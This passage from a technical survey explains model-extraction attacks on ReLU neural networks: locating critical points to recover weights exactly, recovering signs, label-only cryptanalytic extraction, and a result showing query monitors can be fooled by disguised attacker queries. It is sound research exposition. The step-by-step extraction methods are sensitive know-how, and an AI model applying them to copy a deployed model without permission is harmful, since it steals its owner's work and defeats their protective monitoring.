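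Ari Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, showed that such monitoring has limits. An observational defence inspects a client's queries and decides whether to accept the client. Karchmer calls it complete if it lets ordinary customers use the model freely, and sound if it stops anyone who would otherwise copy the model. He proved that, if a certain cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient defence with a basic form of completeness can also be sound for models that a decision tree of moderate size can compute.

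The assumption concerns learning parity with noise. In this problem, someone picks a secret string of bits and publishes many random strings, each labeled with whether the number of positions where it and the secret both have a 1 is odd or even. Some of the labels are wrong. If they were all correct, the secret could be recovered by solving linear equations, but cryptographers know of no efficient method that works despite the errors. Karchmer assumes that even algorithms with a subexponential running time fail.

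The proof uses this hardness to disguise an attack. The attacker's queries contain a hidden structure that it uses to interpret the answers. To any efficient observer who doesn't know the secret, the queries look like those of an ordinary customer, so a monitor that accepts the customer must almost always accept the attacker too. The attacker can prepare all the queries in advance, without knowing the details of how the monitor works.

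The theorem doesn't rule out every effective monitor. It covers decision trees, so it provides no attack on a typical image classifier, and it leaves open whether an attacker could disguise useful queries as the photographs or sentences that real customers send. The number of queries the attack needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it could still exceed a per-customer cap. The theorem also doesn't apply to owners who alter their answers, although they then face the trade-off with utility loss.

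## When can a network's weights be recovered exactly from its answers?

An attacker who knows that the victim is a ReLU network and receives its full, precise outputs can try to solve for the weights rather than just build an approximate copy. The attacker derives the equations from the points where the network's slope changes.

A ReLU unit computes z = w·x + b from its inputs x and outputs max(0, z). It is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative. As long as no unit switches state, each one either always outputs zero or always outputs z, so the network's output is a linear function of its input. The network is therefore piecewise linear, with the input space divided into regions and a single linear function in each. An input at which some unit's z is zero is a critical point. The output is continuous there, but its slope usually changes abruptly, and an attacker can detect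 the change from the network's answers.

### Two units and two kinks

Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = 2·relu(x − 1) − relu(x − 3).

Below 1 both units are inactive, so the slope is 0. Between 1 and 3 only the first unit is active, and the slope is 2. Above 3 both are active, and the slope is 2 − 1 = 1. The graph has kinks at 1 and 3.

An attacker can locate a kink exactly with a few queries. Two queries near x = 2 show that the network computes 2x − 2 there, and two near x = 5 show that it computes x + 1. These lines cross at x = 3, where both equal 4. If the network also returns 4 at x = 3, then, barring a coincidence, this is the only kink between 2 and 5. If the attacker starts from 0 and 5 instead, the lines are 0 and x + 1, which cross at −1. This is outside the interval, so there must be several kinks, and the attacker splits the interval and tries again.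 Carlini and colleagues use this shortcut because each step of repeated halving gives only one more binary digit of a kink's position.

Suppose a hidden unit contributes a·relu(wx + b) to the output. Its kink is at −b/w, and the slope changes there by a·|w|. If the kink is at 1 and the slope changes by 2, the attacker learns that b/w = −1 and a·|w| = 2. The attacker can't determine a and w separately, because 2·relu(x − 1) and relu(2x − 2) are the same function. The order of the units also remains unknown.

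The attacker also can't tell from a kink on which side its unit is active. For any z, relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, so reversing a unit changes the output by a linear function, which has no kink. The two units in the example allow four combinations of active sides, and each reproduces f if the attacker adds the right linear function.

| First unit active | Second unit active | Function to add |
|---|---|---|
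| Above 1 | Above 3 | 0 |
| Below 1 | Above 3 | 2x − 2 |
| Above 1 | Below 3 | 3 − x |
| Below 1 | Below 3 | x + 1 |

A network with two hidden units and an output bias can add a constant but not a multiple of x, so only the first row fits, and the answers determine the signs. The answers don't determine the signs for relu(x − 1) − relu(x − 3), which equals relu(1 − x) − relu(3 − x) + 2 at every x. An attacker can reverse a group of units without changing the function if their products a·w add up to zero, because the output bias can absorb the remaining constant. Random weights almost never satisfy this condition exactly.

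Finding the signs may be slow even if only one combination fits. If the network has a single input, the attacker has to work out which slope changes add up to an observed slope, and the number of combinations doubles with each unit. If the network has many inputs, each slope change is a vector. When these vectors are linearly independent, solving one linear system gives all the signs.

If the network has one hidden layer, an attacker who only wants a functionally equivalent copy can skip the search. The attacker picks any row of the table and builds the missing linear function from two extra units, since z = relu(z) − relu(−z). The copy is therefore slightly larger than the victim.

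### What "exact" can mean

Queries can at best recover a ReLU network's weights up to reordering and positive rescaling of its units. The two-unit network has seven parameters: two incoming weights, two biases, two outgoing weights and an output bias. Its function depends on only five numbers: two kink positions, two slope changes and a constant. The other two degrees of freedom are the scales of the two hidden units.

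An identifiability theorem states when a network's complete function determines its weights up to such symmetries. Charles Fefferman proved one in 1994 for networks whose units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Apart from certain degenerate cases, the network's function determines the number of layers, their widths and all the weights, up to reordering and sign flips. (Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights changes nothing.) The theorem assumes that the output is known at every input, and it doesn't provide a practical way to calculate the weights. Attacks that look for kinks can't provide one either, because a tanh network's function has no kinks.

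Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, studied ReLU networks with one output, at least two units in each hidden layer, and layers that never get wider from input to output. They proved that every such architecture has at least one setting of the weights that the network's function determines, up to reordering and rescaling of units, among all non-degenerate networks with that architecture. The theorem guarantees only that such weights exist. Phuong and Lampert constructed theirs so that the critical points of different layers intersect often enough to show which layer each unit belongs to, which may not be true of a trained network.

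In fact many networks have further symmetries. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that such networks occupy a positive volume of the space of weights, so random weights can produce one. A unit in a second hidden layer shows how this happens:

relu(1 − relu(x) + w·relu(x − 2)).

When x is below 2, w multiplies zero, and when x is above 2, the unit is inactive for every w up to 1. The network therefore computes the same function with w = 0.9 as with w = −50, so no query can distinguish the two values. Even after a small change to the other weights, w could still vary without changing the function.

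*Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function depends on the weights themselves, even within one architecture. Carlini and colleagues may have encountered the same problem in practice. Some of their copies agreed with the victim to within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ on nearly all inputs, but the researchers couldn't match the two sets of weights by reordering and rescaling. They suspected that the networks had additional symmetries.

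Exact recovery of a ReLU network therefore means functional equivalence, up to rounding errors.

### One hidden layer

With several inputs, the critical points of a first-layer unit form a hyperplane, w·x + b = 0, which is a line when there are two inputs. Crossing it changes the output's gradient, the list of its slopes in each input direction, by a·w. Consider a unit that contributes

2·relu(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5).

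When the neuron becomes active, the slope along x₁ changes by 6 and the slope along x₂ by 8, so the incoming weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. Any critical point then gives the bias. At (1, 0.5), for example, 3x₁ + 4x₂ equals 5, so the bias is −5 on this scale.

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), Milli, Schmidt, Dragan and Hardt analysed an attacker who receives these gradients directly, as might happen if a service disclosed them to explain its predictions. The attacker searches a random line through the input space for places where the gradient changes. A long enough line crosses every unit's hyperplane unless it runs parallel to one. Milli and colleagues proved that about h·log h gradient queries are enough for a network with h hidden units whose weight vectors are linearly independent, regardless of the number of inputs. Linear independence requires at least as many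 inputs as hidden units. It also rules out reversible groups of units, because no combination of the vectors a·w can then add up to zero.

Most services return only outputs, so Jagielski and colleagues estimated the gradients from small differences between answers. Each estimate takes about one query per input coordinate, so the total number of queries grows roughly with the number of input coordinates times the number of hidden units, which is also roughly the number of weights. Later authors sometimes describe the attack as requiring gradients, but Carlini and Jagielski, who both worked on it, report that it used differences.

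In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the earlier attack sent about 1.2 million queries to a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and about 100,000 parameters, or 12 queries per parameter. But small errors in the estimated weights added up, and the copy's output could be wrong by as much as 34. Their own attack took 3.0 million queries and reduced the worst-case error to about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Extracting this network took less than an hour.

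### How deeper units reveal themselves

In a deeper network, the attacker has to determine which layer each critical point belongs to. Rolnick and Körding used the shape of the critical points to do this. Suppose a unit in the second hidden layer computes

z = u₁·relu(x₁) + u₂·relu(x₂) − 1,

with u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 1, and consider inputs with x₂ above 0. When x₁ is negative, the critical points lie on the horizontal line x₂ = 1. When x₁ is positive, they lie on x₂ = 1 − x₁. The line bends at x₁ = 0, exactly where a first-layer unit switches. The slope after the bend is −u₁/u₂, so it also reveals the ratio of the weights between the layers.

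A first-layer unit's critical points form a hyperplane without bends. Those of a deeper unit bend wherever they meet the critical points of a unit in an earlier layer. Rolnick and Körding proved that these intersections determine the architecture and all the hidden layers' weights, up to reordering and rescaling. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the architecture beforehand. The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks of any depth and holds for all but a negligible set of those that satisfy two conditions:

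- The network's linear function changes at every boundary between regions. This fails if, for example, an entire layer outputs zero on both sides of a boundary.
- The critical points of any two connected units intersect. The unit with the invisible weight w breaks this condition, because it is inactive at x = 2, where the first-layer unit switches.

Networks with invisible weights occupy a positive volume of parameter space, so the second condition excludes more than a few exceptional cases. When the condition fails for some pairs of units, the attacker can still recover the weights connecting the other pairs.

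Rolnick and Körding also proved that their algorithm recovers the network if its search finds the required intersections. They didn't prove how many queries the search takes. For the first layer, they estimated that the number is proportional to the product of the number of inputs, the total number of hidden units, and a logarithmic factor. For deeper layers, it depends on how the critical points intersect.

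The experiments covered fewer cases than the theorem. The algorithm accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two or more layers, including some trained on handwritten digits. It also recovered most of the second layer in networks whose first layer had ten units, but sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights.

### Recovering one layer at a time

Carlini and colleagues made the attack on deeper networks far more efficient. They assumed that the attacker can choose any input, receives 64-bit answers, and knows the architecture. The attack recovers the first layer, uses it to calculate the inputs to the second, and continues layer by layer to the output.

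To find the first layer, the attacker calculates weight ratios at many critical points as if they all belonged to first-layer units, then keeps the ratios that recur. Points from the same first-layer unit all give the same ratios, while points from a deeper unit give inconsistent ones because the surface they lie on bends.

Later layers are harder because the attacker can control their inputs only through the layers before them. At a given critical point, typically about half of the previous layer's units are inactive and output zero, so the attacker cannot learn the weights attached to them from that point. The attacker needs several critical points of the same unit, with different previous-layer units active at each. Suppose one point gives the first two weights in the ratio 1 to 2, and another gives the second and third in the ratio 2 to 5. The three weights are then in the ratio 1 to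 2 to 5.

Rounding errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. They corrected the errors by using each partly recovered layer to predict new critical points, finding the true ones nearby, and solving for the weights again.

The table gives the results of their comparisons. A network written as 10-20-20-1 has ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and one output. The errors are upper bounds on the difference between the copy's output and the victim's anywhere in the tested domain. Calculating the largest difference exactly is NP-hard, even when both sets of weights are known.

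| Network | Attack | Queries | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | Rolnick and Körding | 4.2 million | 0.09 |
| 10-10-10-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10-20-20-1 | Rolnick and Körding | 34 million | Failed in ten attempts |
| 10-20-20-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

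The largest of these deeper networks has only about 4,000 parameters, because the attack takes too long on wide hidden layers. Weight ratios don't show on which side of its critical points a unit is active. The attacker has to work this out for every unit in a layer before moving to the next layer, because otherwise the next layer's inputs are unknown.

If each layer is sufficiently narrower than the one before, the attacker can find a small input change that affects only one unit in the layer. The output changes only if that unit is active. In networks with wider layers, such a change may not exist, so Carlini and colleagues try every combination of signs in the layer and check which one is consistent with critical points in the next layer. This doesn't require many more queries, but the computing time doubles with each additional unit. A layer of 20 units has about a million combinations,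 and a layer of 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

### Finding the signs in polynomial time

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this search with methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Their main method tests one unit at a time. The attacker starts at one of the unit's critical points and moves the input slightly both ways along the direction that changes the unit's z the most. The unit passes this change on to the output only on the side where it is active, so the attacker guesses that the active side is the one where the output changes more.

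Other units respond to the same movement and can cause a wrong guess. Suppose the target unit, when active, would contribute 3 to the change in output and the other units together would contribute 1. The output changes by 4 on the active side and by −1 on the other, so the guess is correct. If the other units contribute −2 instead, the output changes by 1 on the active side and by 2 on the other, and the guess is wrong. The guess is correct whenever the two contributions have the same sign, or the target's is more than twice as large as the others'. Later layers weight the contributions differently at different critical points, so the attacker repeats the test at many points and takes a majority vote.

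This majority vote is less reliable in the last hidden layer. The output weights there are the same for every input, so repeating the test hardly helps if a unit's output weight is very small. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore use the fixed weights to set up a linear system that gives all the signs in that layer. They solve a different linear system for early layers, where the attacker still has enough control over the inputs. That method needs 257 queries for a layer of 256 units.

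They tested sign recovery on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.25 million parameters. In the five middle layers, they relied on a majority vote over 200 critical points to determine each unit's sign, and the vote was wrong for three of 1,280 units. All three votes were close, the narrowest being 105 to 95, and they expected more critical points to correct the errors.

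The test was not a complete extraction, because the attacker already had every unit's weight ratios. Canales-Martínez and colleagues rely on the earlier attack to provide these, but they didn't run it on this network. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reports that Foerster and colleagues later combined both steps on networks with up to 100 hidden units and found that recovering the ratios took most of the time. The reported time of about 32 minutes for the CIFAR-10 signs also assumes that 256 processor cores work on separate units simultaneously. At the measured average of 234 seconds per unit, testing the middle layers one unit at a time would take about 83 hours.

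The classifier was also weaker than most used in practice. It had only fully connected layers and classified 52.5% of test images correctly, whereas the ResNet20 in the MRC experiments reached 90.94%. Still, going from layers of 20 units to layers of 256 is a large advance that exhaustive search could not have achieved.

### Which claims have proofs

Canales-Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like most attacks on ciphers, is heuristic. They support the majority vote with a rough calculation for random networks. If the attacker can move a layer's n inputs in only d independent directions, the target unit's signal is multiplied by √(d/n), while the noise from the other units stays about the same. In the CIFAR-10 network, d levelled off at about 68 out of 256, which would reduce the signal by about half. The calculation makes the method's success plausible but doesn't prove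 that 200 critical points are enough for every network, or that a search will find them. A unit that almost never switches may have no critical point that the attacker can reach.

The query counts of Carlini and colleagues also come partly from experiments. Their argument for separating the layers assumes that points from deeper units will not give matching ratios by chance, and that random lines cross all the units' critical points about equally often. Both assumptions are reasonable for ordinary networks, but someone could design a network that violates them.

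*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives an algorithm that uses chosen queries to learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer, including over-parameterised ones, without an independence condition. The number of queries and the computing time are polynomial in all the relevant quantities, including the accuracy required. The algorithm guarantees a small average squared error on inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which is weaker than exact recovery.

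A simple network shows why a guarantee for every network has to settle for approximation:

1,000·relu(x) − 1,000·relu(x − 0.000001).

The output never exceeds 0.001, even though the outgoing weights are huge. To recover both units, an attacker would have to distinguish kinks that are a millionth apart, and a designer could make the gap even smaller. A copy that always outputs zero is wrong by at most 0.001, so an algorithm that only needs a small average error can ignore such pairs.

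In *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extraction a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (2021), Daniely and Granot proved that many networks can be recovered exactly from membership queries, which are queries the attacker chooses. They gave one algorithm for networks with a single hidden layer and another for a broad class with two hidden layers, including most networks whose first hidden layer has fewer units than both the input and the second hidden layer. Both algorithms require mild conditions that exclude special alignments of the weights.

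Choosing the queries is important in these results. Blum and Rivest proved in 1993 that, if someone else supplies the inputs and answers, even deciding whether a network of three threshold units fits them is NP-complete. An attacker who chooses the inputs can instead query points along a line until a unit switches. The attacker still needs precise answers. Rounding distorts slopes estimated from nearby queries, as it did for the single-direction victim, and here taking larger steps to compensate may cross several kinks at once. Rolnick and Körding, and Carlini and colleagues, both say that adding noise to the answers would defeat their attacks.

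## Do the exact-recovery results hold for deep networks, label-only answers and unknown architectures?

The exact attacks described so far require outputs in 64-bit precision, freely chosen inputs, a known architecture and fully connected ReLU layers. Since 2024, cryptographers have tried to remove some of these requirements, especially the need for precise outputs.

### What labels reveal about a unit

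With label-only answers, most critical points are invisible, because the label usually stays the same when a unit switches. But if a unit switches at a point on the boundary between two classes, the boundary changes direction there. Take a victim with two inputs that answers "yes" when

f(x) = relu(x₂) − relu(x₁) − 1

is positive, and "no" otherwise. Where x₁ is negative, the boundary between "yes" and "no" is the line x₂ = 1. Where x₁ is positive, it is the line x₂ = 1 + x₁. The boundary bends at (0, 1), where the unit relu(x₁) switches. An attacker can find points on the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between a "yes" input and a "no" input, and can then trace both lines to the bend.

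With three inputs, the boundary is a surface made of flat pieces, and the critical points of a first-layer unit form a plane. The surface creases along the line where the two meet. A single crease lies in infinitely many planes, but two different creases made by the same unit determine its plane and therefore the ratios of its weights. Once the attacker knows the first layer, the same method applies to the second, and so on.

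The example's other unit, relu(x₂), switches at x₂ = 0, which the class boundary never reaches. The network

relu(x₂ + 0.5) − relu(x₁) − 1.5

gives the same label as the victim for every input, so no number of queries can distinguish the two, even if the attacker knows the architecture. With label-only answers, functional equivalence can therefore only mean equal labels. The two networks' outputs differ at (0, −1), for example, where they are −1 and −1.5.

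### Two claims about running time

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first label-only attack designed to recover all of a ReLU network's weights. The attack applies to networks with a single output and is meant to produce a copy whose output is a fixed positive multiple of the victim's. No attack could guarantee such a copy in the example above.

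The main difficulty, as Chen and colleagues explain, is that a point on the class boundary doesn't by itself reveal the state of any unit. Their attack has to work out which units are active, and this becomes expensive very quickly. For d inputs, n hidden units and k hidden layers, they estimate that the number of queries grows like d·2ⁿ, times a logarithmic factor for precision. The computing time grows like

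n·2^(n² + n + k).

This expression is about 17 million for four hidden units in two layers and about 5 × 10³⁴ for ten units. Chen and colleagues report victims with up to 100,000 parameters, but according to Carlini and colleagues none had more than four hidden units. Nearly all the parameters in the largest victims must have been weights on connections to tens of thousands of inputs. The number of hidden units is therefore a better guide to the difficulty of an attack than the number of parameters.

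Later in 2024, Carlini and colleagues claimed that both the number of queries and the computing time could be polynomial in the size of the network. Their main example was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters. They estimated that the earlier attack would have needed about 2²⁵⁶ steps to extract this network. They said their attack can fail in special cases, such as when a unit has no effect on the shape of the class boundary, but considered such cases unlikely in normally trained networks.

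### Units that almost never switch

The polynomial claim assumes that the attacker can find creases for every unit with a polynomial number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this assumption fails in deep networks because some units almost never switch between active and inactive. They call a unit persistent if it is inactive on at most a tiny fraction ε of inputs, and dead if it is active on at most that fraction.

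To look for such units, they trained 20-layer classifiers with 256 units per hidden layer on images of handwritten digits and clothing. They then fed the networks Gaussian noise and recorded how often each unit was active. In each layer, they looked at the unit with the lowest probability of being active and the unit with the lowest probability of being inactive. Both probabilities fell exponentially with depth.

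Units that seldom switch also produce few creases. If a unit is active with probability p, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). Among a million creases, each unit's share was roughly proportional to this probability, which is about two in a million when p is 0.999999.

A rough calculation suggests why depth has this effect, at least before training. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a layer's outputs for different inputs tend to point in similar directions, and each further layer makes them more similar. In a wide network with standard random weights and zero biases, two perpendicular inputs give outputs with a cosine of about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. The value z that a unit computes then has a large part shared by all inputs and a small part that varies. In a layer of 256 units, one or two typically have a shared part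 more than 2.5 standard deviations above zero. If the varying part is roughly Gaussian, a unit whose shared part is 2.5 standard deviations above zero is inactive on about 0.7% of inputs after two layers and about four in 100 billion after ten.

An attacker can ignore a dead unit with little effect on accuracy, because it outputs zero on almost every input. A persistent unit passes its value on to the next layer, so leaving it out distorts the equations for that layer's weights. Ito and colleagues derived an upper bound on the angle between the recovered and true weights, and the bound closely matched their experiments. When they left out one persistent unit in the ninth layer, the error in the tenth fell at first as they used more creases, then levelled off. The error was smaller in wider networks, although an attacker can't choose the victim's width. Quadrupling the width reduced the angle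 to somewhat less than half.

They also found a way around the problem, which they call cross-layer extraction. A ReLU that is always active has no effect, so the persistent unit is linear and the attacker can recover its weights from the layer after it. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are outputs of a layer that the attacker has already recovered. A persistent unit in the next layer computes 2h₁ + h₂ + 5, and an ordinary unit in the same layer outputs q. In the layer after that, a unit switches when

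3q + 4(2h₁ + h₂ + 5) − 50 = 0, or 3q + 8h₁ + 4h₂ = 30.

With enough points where this unit switches, the attacker can recover the ratio of the persistent unit's weights, 8 to 4. The copy then contains a linear unit in place of the persistent one. If a layer has several persistent units, the attacker learns only combinations of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce the units' effect. Ito and colleagues tested the method on layers of 64, 128 and 256 units that contained 1, 2 and 13 persistent ones. It found the correct number of persistent units each time, and the recovered combinations matched the true ones to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸.

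If the rest of the attack succeeds, a copy that treats s units as fixed can be wrong only on inputs where at least one of them switches to its rarer state. If each of these units is in its rarer state on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the copy is correct on at least a fraction 1 − sε of inputs.

The dispute over running time therefore depends partly on the attacker's goal. If the copy must match the victim's labels everywhere, the attacker has to find every switch that affects a label, however rare, but if the copy may be wrong on a fraction δ of inputs, the attacker can ignore switches rarer than δ/s. This suggests that the number of queries could be polynomial in the network's size and 1/δ, although Ito and colleagues don't prove this. They also don't prove that every attack takes exponential time, since they measured only one way of searching for creases, starting from Gaussian inputs.

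### Finding the signs from creases

Label-only attacks also have to find each unit's sign, meaning which side it is active on. Carlini and colleagues walk along the class boundary in both directions from a crease. The unit affects later layers only on its active side, so a later unit should switch sooner on that side. A single walk can give the wrong sign, so the attacker takes a vote across walks from about 100 creases for a first-layer unit and about 1,000 for a deeper one.

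In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out that Carlini and colleagues never carried out these walks on a trained network using labels alone. In the CIFAR-10 test, Carlini and colleagues' program calculated the direction of the boundary and the states of the units from the victim's weights. A later version of their paper includes a complete label-only attack, but on an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 units. The network's weights are orthogonal, and its biases make each unit active on about half the inputs, which makes the signs much easier to find.

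The new method finds the signs without walking. In the two-input example, the class boundary is perpendicular to (0, 1) on one side of the bend and to (−1, 1) on the other. The weights of relu(x₁) are (1, 0), and their cosine is 0 with the first direction and about −0.71 with the second. An active unit adds a multiple of its own weights to the boundary's perpendicular direction, so the second side, where the cosine is nonzero, is the active one. If the attacker mistakenly uses (−1, 0) as the weights, the cosines are 0 and about 0.71, so their absolute values still identify the active side.

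In a larger network other units also affect the direction of the boundary, so a single crease can mislead. The attacker averages the difference between the two squared cosines over many creases, after correcting for directions that many units share. For a layer of d units, Ito and colleagues estimate a mean difference of about 4/d and a standard deviation of about 8.9/d. With N creases, the mean is three standard errors from zero when

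4 = 3 × 8.9/√N,

which gives N ≈ 45, whatever the width.

In a test on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units, both methods were given 50 exact creases per unit and the exact weights of the earlier layers. The new method found 506 of the 510 signs in the second to fifth layers, while the older method, which walks along the boundary, found 337. Guessing would find about 255. The comparison shows that the new method needs less data, but the older one might have matched its accuracy with the hundreds of creases it normally uses.

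### Complete attacks on deeper networks

In a complete attack, the attacker has to work with errors from earlier layers. Even with full-output answers, such attacks have only gradually reached deeper networks. Foerster and colleagues recommended trying both signs for the few units whose signs are hard to determine, but Carlini and colleagues doubt that this would work for networks with thousands of units. The victims in that study had at most two hidden layers.

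Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues demonstrated complete full-output attacks on trained networks in *Navigating the Deep*, which appeared at the Eurocrypt conference in 2026. As Ito and colleagues recount, they identified weights that a unit's own critical points cannot reveal. Suppose a second-layer unit computes

relu(relu(x) + w·relu(x − 2) − 1), with w positive.

The unit switches at x = 1, where relu(x − 2) is zero, so its critical point contains no information about w. Yet w affects the unit's output whenever x is above 2. An attack that recovers the unit only from its critical point will miss w. Liu and colleagues found that such unreachable weights reduced the share of each layer they could recover, particularly in deeper layers. Critical points from a later layer could also look as if they belonged to the current one, which produced units that don't exist.

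Ito and colleagues faced both problems in the label-only setting, and also found that an attacker may mistake a flat piece of the class boundary for a unit when many creases lie on it. They tested candidate units by checking whether the boundary bent where predicted, and used cross-layer extraction for the unreachable weights. They attacked four networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained on images of digits or clothing. In every case, they recovered all the hidden units except those active on at most 1% of Gaussian inputs. The recovered weight vectors, scaled to length 1, were within 10⁻⁵ of the true ones.

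The copies agreed with the victim networks on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs, but these inputs were Gaussian noise. The figures may not hold for images, because a unit that is nearly always inactive on noise could matter there. Ito and colleagues recovered every unit in the network with the lowest agreement, so missing units don't explain its disagreements, and numerical errors are a more likely cause.

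The attack used about 5.3 billion queries on each network with four hidden layers and 106 billion on each with six. Nearly all of these went into finding creases, at about 265,000 queries per crease. At 1,000 queries per second, extracting a six-layer network with about 14,000 parameters would take more than three years. The six-layer networks took 20 times as many queries because the researchers collected 20 times as many creases, so the two totals don't show how fast the number of queries needed grows with depth. None of these networks had persistent units, so the experiments didn't test the main objection to the polynomial claim.

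| Label-only study | Victim's hidden layers | Victim's weights | What the attacker used | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One or two, with at most 4 units in total | Trained and random | Labels | All weights, up to scale |
| Carlini and colleagues | Three of 256 units and one of 64 | Trained | Values from inside the victim | All weights, as reported |
| Carlini and colleagues, later version | Three of 32 units | Artificial | Labels | All weights |
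| Ito and colleagues (2026), sign test | Five of 128 units | Trained | Exact creases and weight ratios | 506 of 510 signs |
| Ito and colleagues (2026), complete attack | Four or six of 16 units | Trained | Labels | All but rarely active units |

Label-only attacks still need high numerical precision. Each label contains little information, but halving an interval 50 times locates the class boundary to within about 10⁻¹⁵ of the interval's original length. This works only if the victim model accepts inputs that differ by such small amounts and calculates precisely enough to distinguish them. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, which have 256 levels per colour value, would deny the attacker most of that precision.

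### Unknown architectures and other units

Rolnick and Körding showed in theory that a network's critical points can reveal how many layers it has and how wide each one is. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned this possibility into complete attacks on deep networks that return their full outputs, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. Their attacker first guesses that a layer has one unit, attempts part of the usual recovery, and raises the guess until the results fit.

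If the attacker overestimates a layer's width, each weight vector recovered in the next layer ends in zeros, one for each extra unit. For example, if a layer has four units and the attacker assumes six, the last two entries are zero because nothing in the next layer depends on the two units that don't exist. The attacker can also construct inputs to test two equalities between outputs, one for each possible sign of a unit. Exactly one equality holds if the assumed width is right, and neither holds if it is too low.

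Shen and colleagues conclude that hiding the architecture is not a promising defence, but their attack still requires raw outputs and fully connected ReLU layers. For the label-only setting, Carlini and colleagues suggest in the later version of their paper that the attacker count the units that appear as more creases are found, and stop when the recovered layers explain every crease. A persistent or dead unit would be easy to miss this way.

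Some other activation functions also have kinks. PReLU, for example, outputs z when z is positive and s·z when z is negative, where training chooses the slope s. If s isn't zero, a unit still responds on both sides of its critical points, so no information disappears when it becomes "inactive". It also has a symmetry that ReLU lacks. For s = ¼,

PReLU with slope ¼ at z = −¼ × (PReLU with slope 4 at −z).

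At z = 8 both sides equal 8, and at z = −8 both equal −2. An attacker can therefore reverse the unit's sign without changing the network's function, as long as they also change the slope and the outgoing weights.

Results for fully connected networks don't automatically transfer to convolutional networks, although convolutional networks with ReLU units are also piecewise linear. A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer in which many weights are zero and many others are equal, whereas the usual arguments assume that each unit's weights are unrelated to its neighbours'. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, also adds kinks that don't come from any ReLU unit.

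### Networks that no efficient attacker can copy

Some ReLU networks are hard to copy even when the attacker chooses the queries, knows the architecture and receives exact outputs, because they compute pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function maps a secret key and a string of bits to an output bit, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from independent coin flips, even by choosing the inputs. An attacker who could predict the output on new inputs noticeably better than by guessing could use those predictions to tell the outputs from coin flips, so no efficient attacker can make even a moderately good copy of these networks.

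Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a circuit with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates can compute such a function. Two ReLU units can replace a gate, because for any whole numbers s and t,

relu(s − t + 1) − relu(s − t)

is 1 when s is at least t, and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network of fixed depth can therefore compute a pseudorandom function of bits.

But attackers can submit fractions as well as bits. If s is halfway between t − 1 and t, the expression equals ½, and the attacker could use such intermediate values to find critical points and recover the key. A construction by Daniely and Vardi prevents this. The network first converts each input number to a bit according to its sign. This conversion is ambiguous only in a narrow band around zero, and if any number lies in that band, another part of the network subtracts a large penalty and a final ReLU sets the output to zero.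 For all other inputs, the answer depends on the key only through one output bit of the pseudorandom function, so real-valued queries are no more useful than bit strings.

Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka refined this technique in 2022. They proved that, under such assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all ReLU networks of a certain constant depth from chosen queries, even approximately on Gaussian inputs. These hard networks must have more than one hidden layer, because the algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka can approximate every network with just one.

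The obstacle is computing time. A few hundred answers would usually be enough to identify a 128-bit key, but trying every key against them would mean testing about 3 × 10³⁸ keys.

The theorem is compatible with successful recovery because it concerns the hardest networks of a given depth. In the construction above, the units that contain the key turn on or off only inside the narrow band, where the output is always zero, so queries can't reveal their critical points. Rolnick and Körding's recovery theorem requires the network's linear function to change at every boundary between regions, so it doesn't apply here.

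Ordinary training also wouldn't produce such a network from examples. Gradient descent is an efficient learning algorithm, so if it could find a network that predicts a pseudorandom function on new inputs, the function would not be pseudorandom. A trained classifier that performs well on new images has learned something an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Its mistakes, and its behaviour on inputs unlike its training data, could still be harder to copy.

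An owner could modify a useful classifier so that a pseudorandom function determines its answers only on inputs that no customer sends. An efficient attacker could then no longer achieve functional equivalence over the whole input space, but could still copy the classifier with high fidelity on the inputs customers send.

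## What can be proved about extracting language models?

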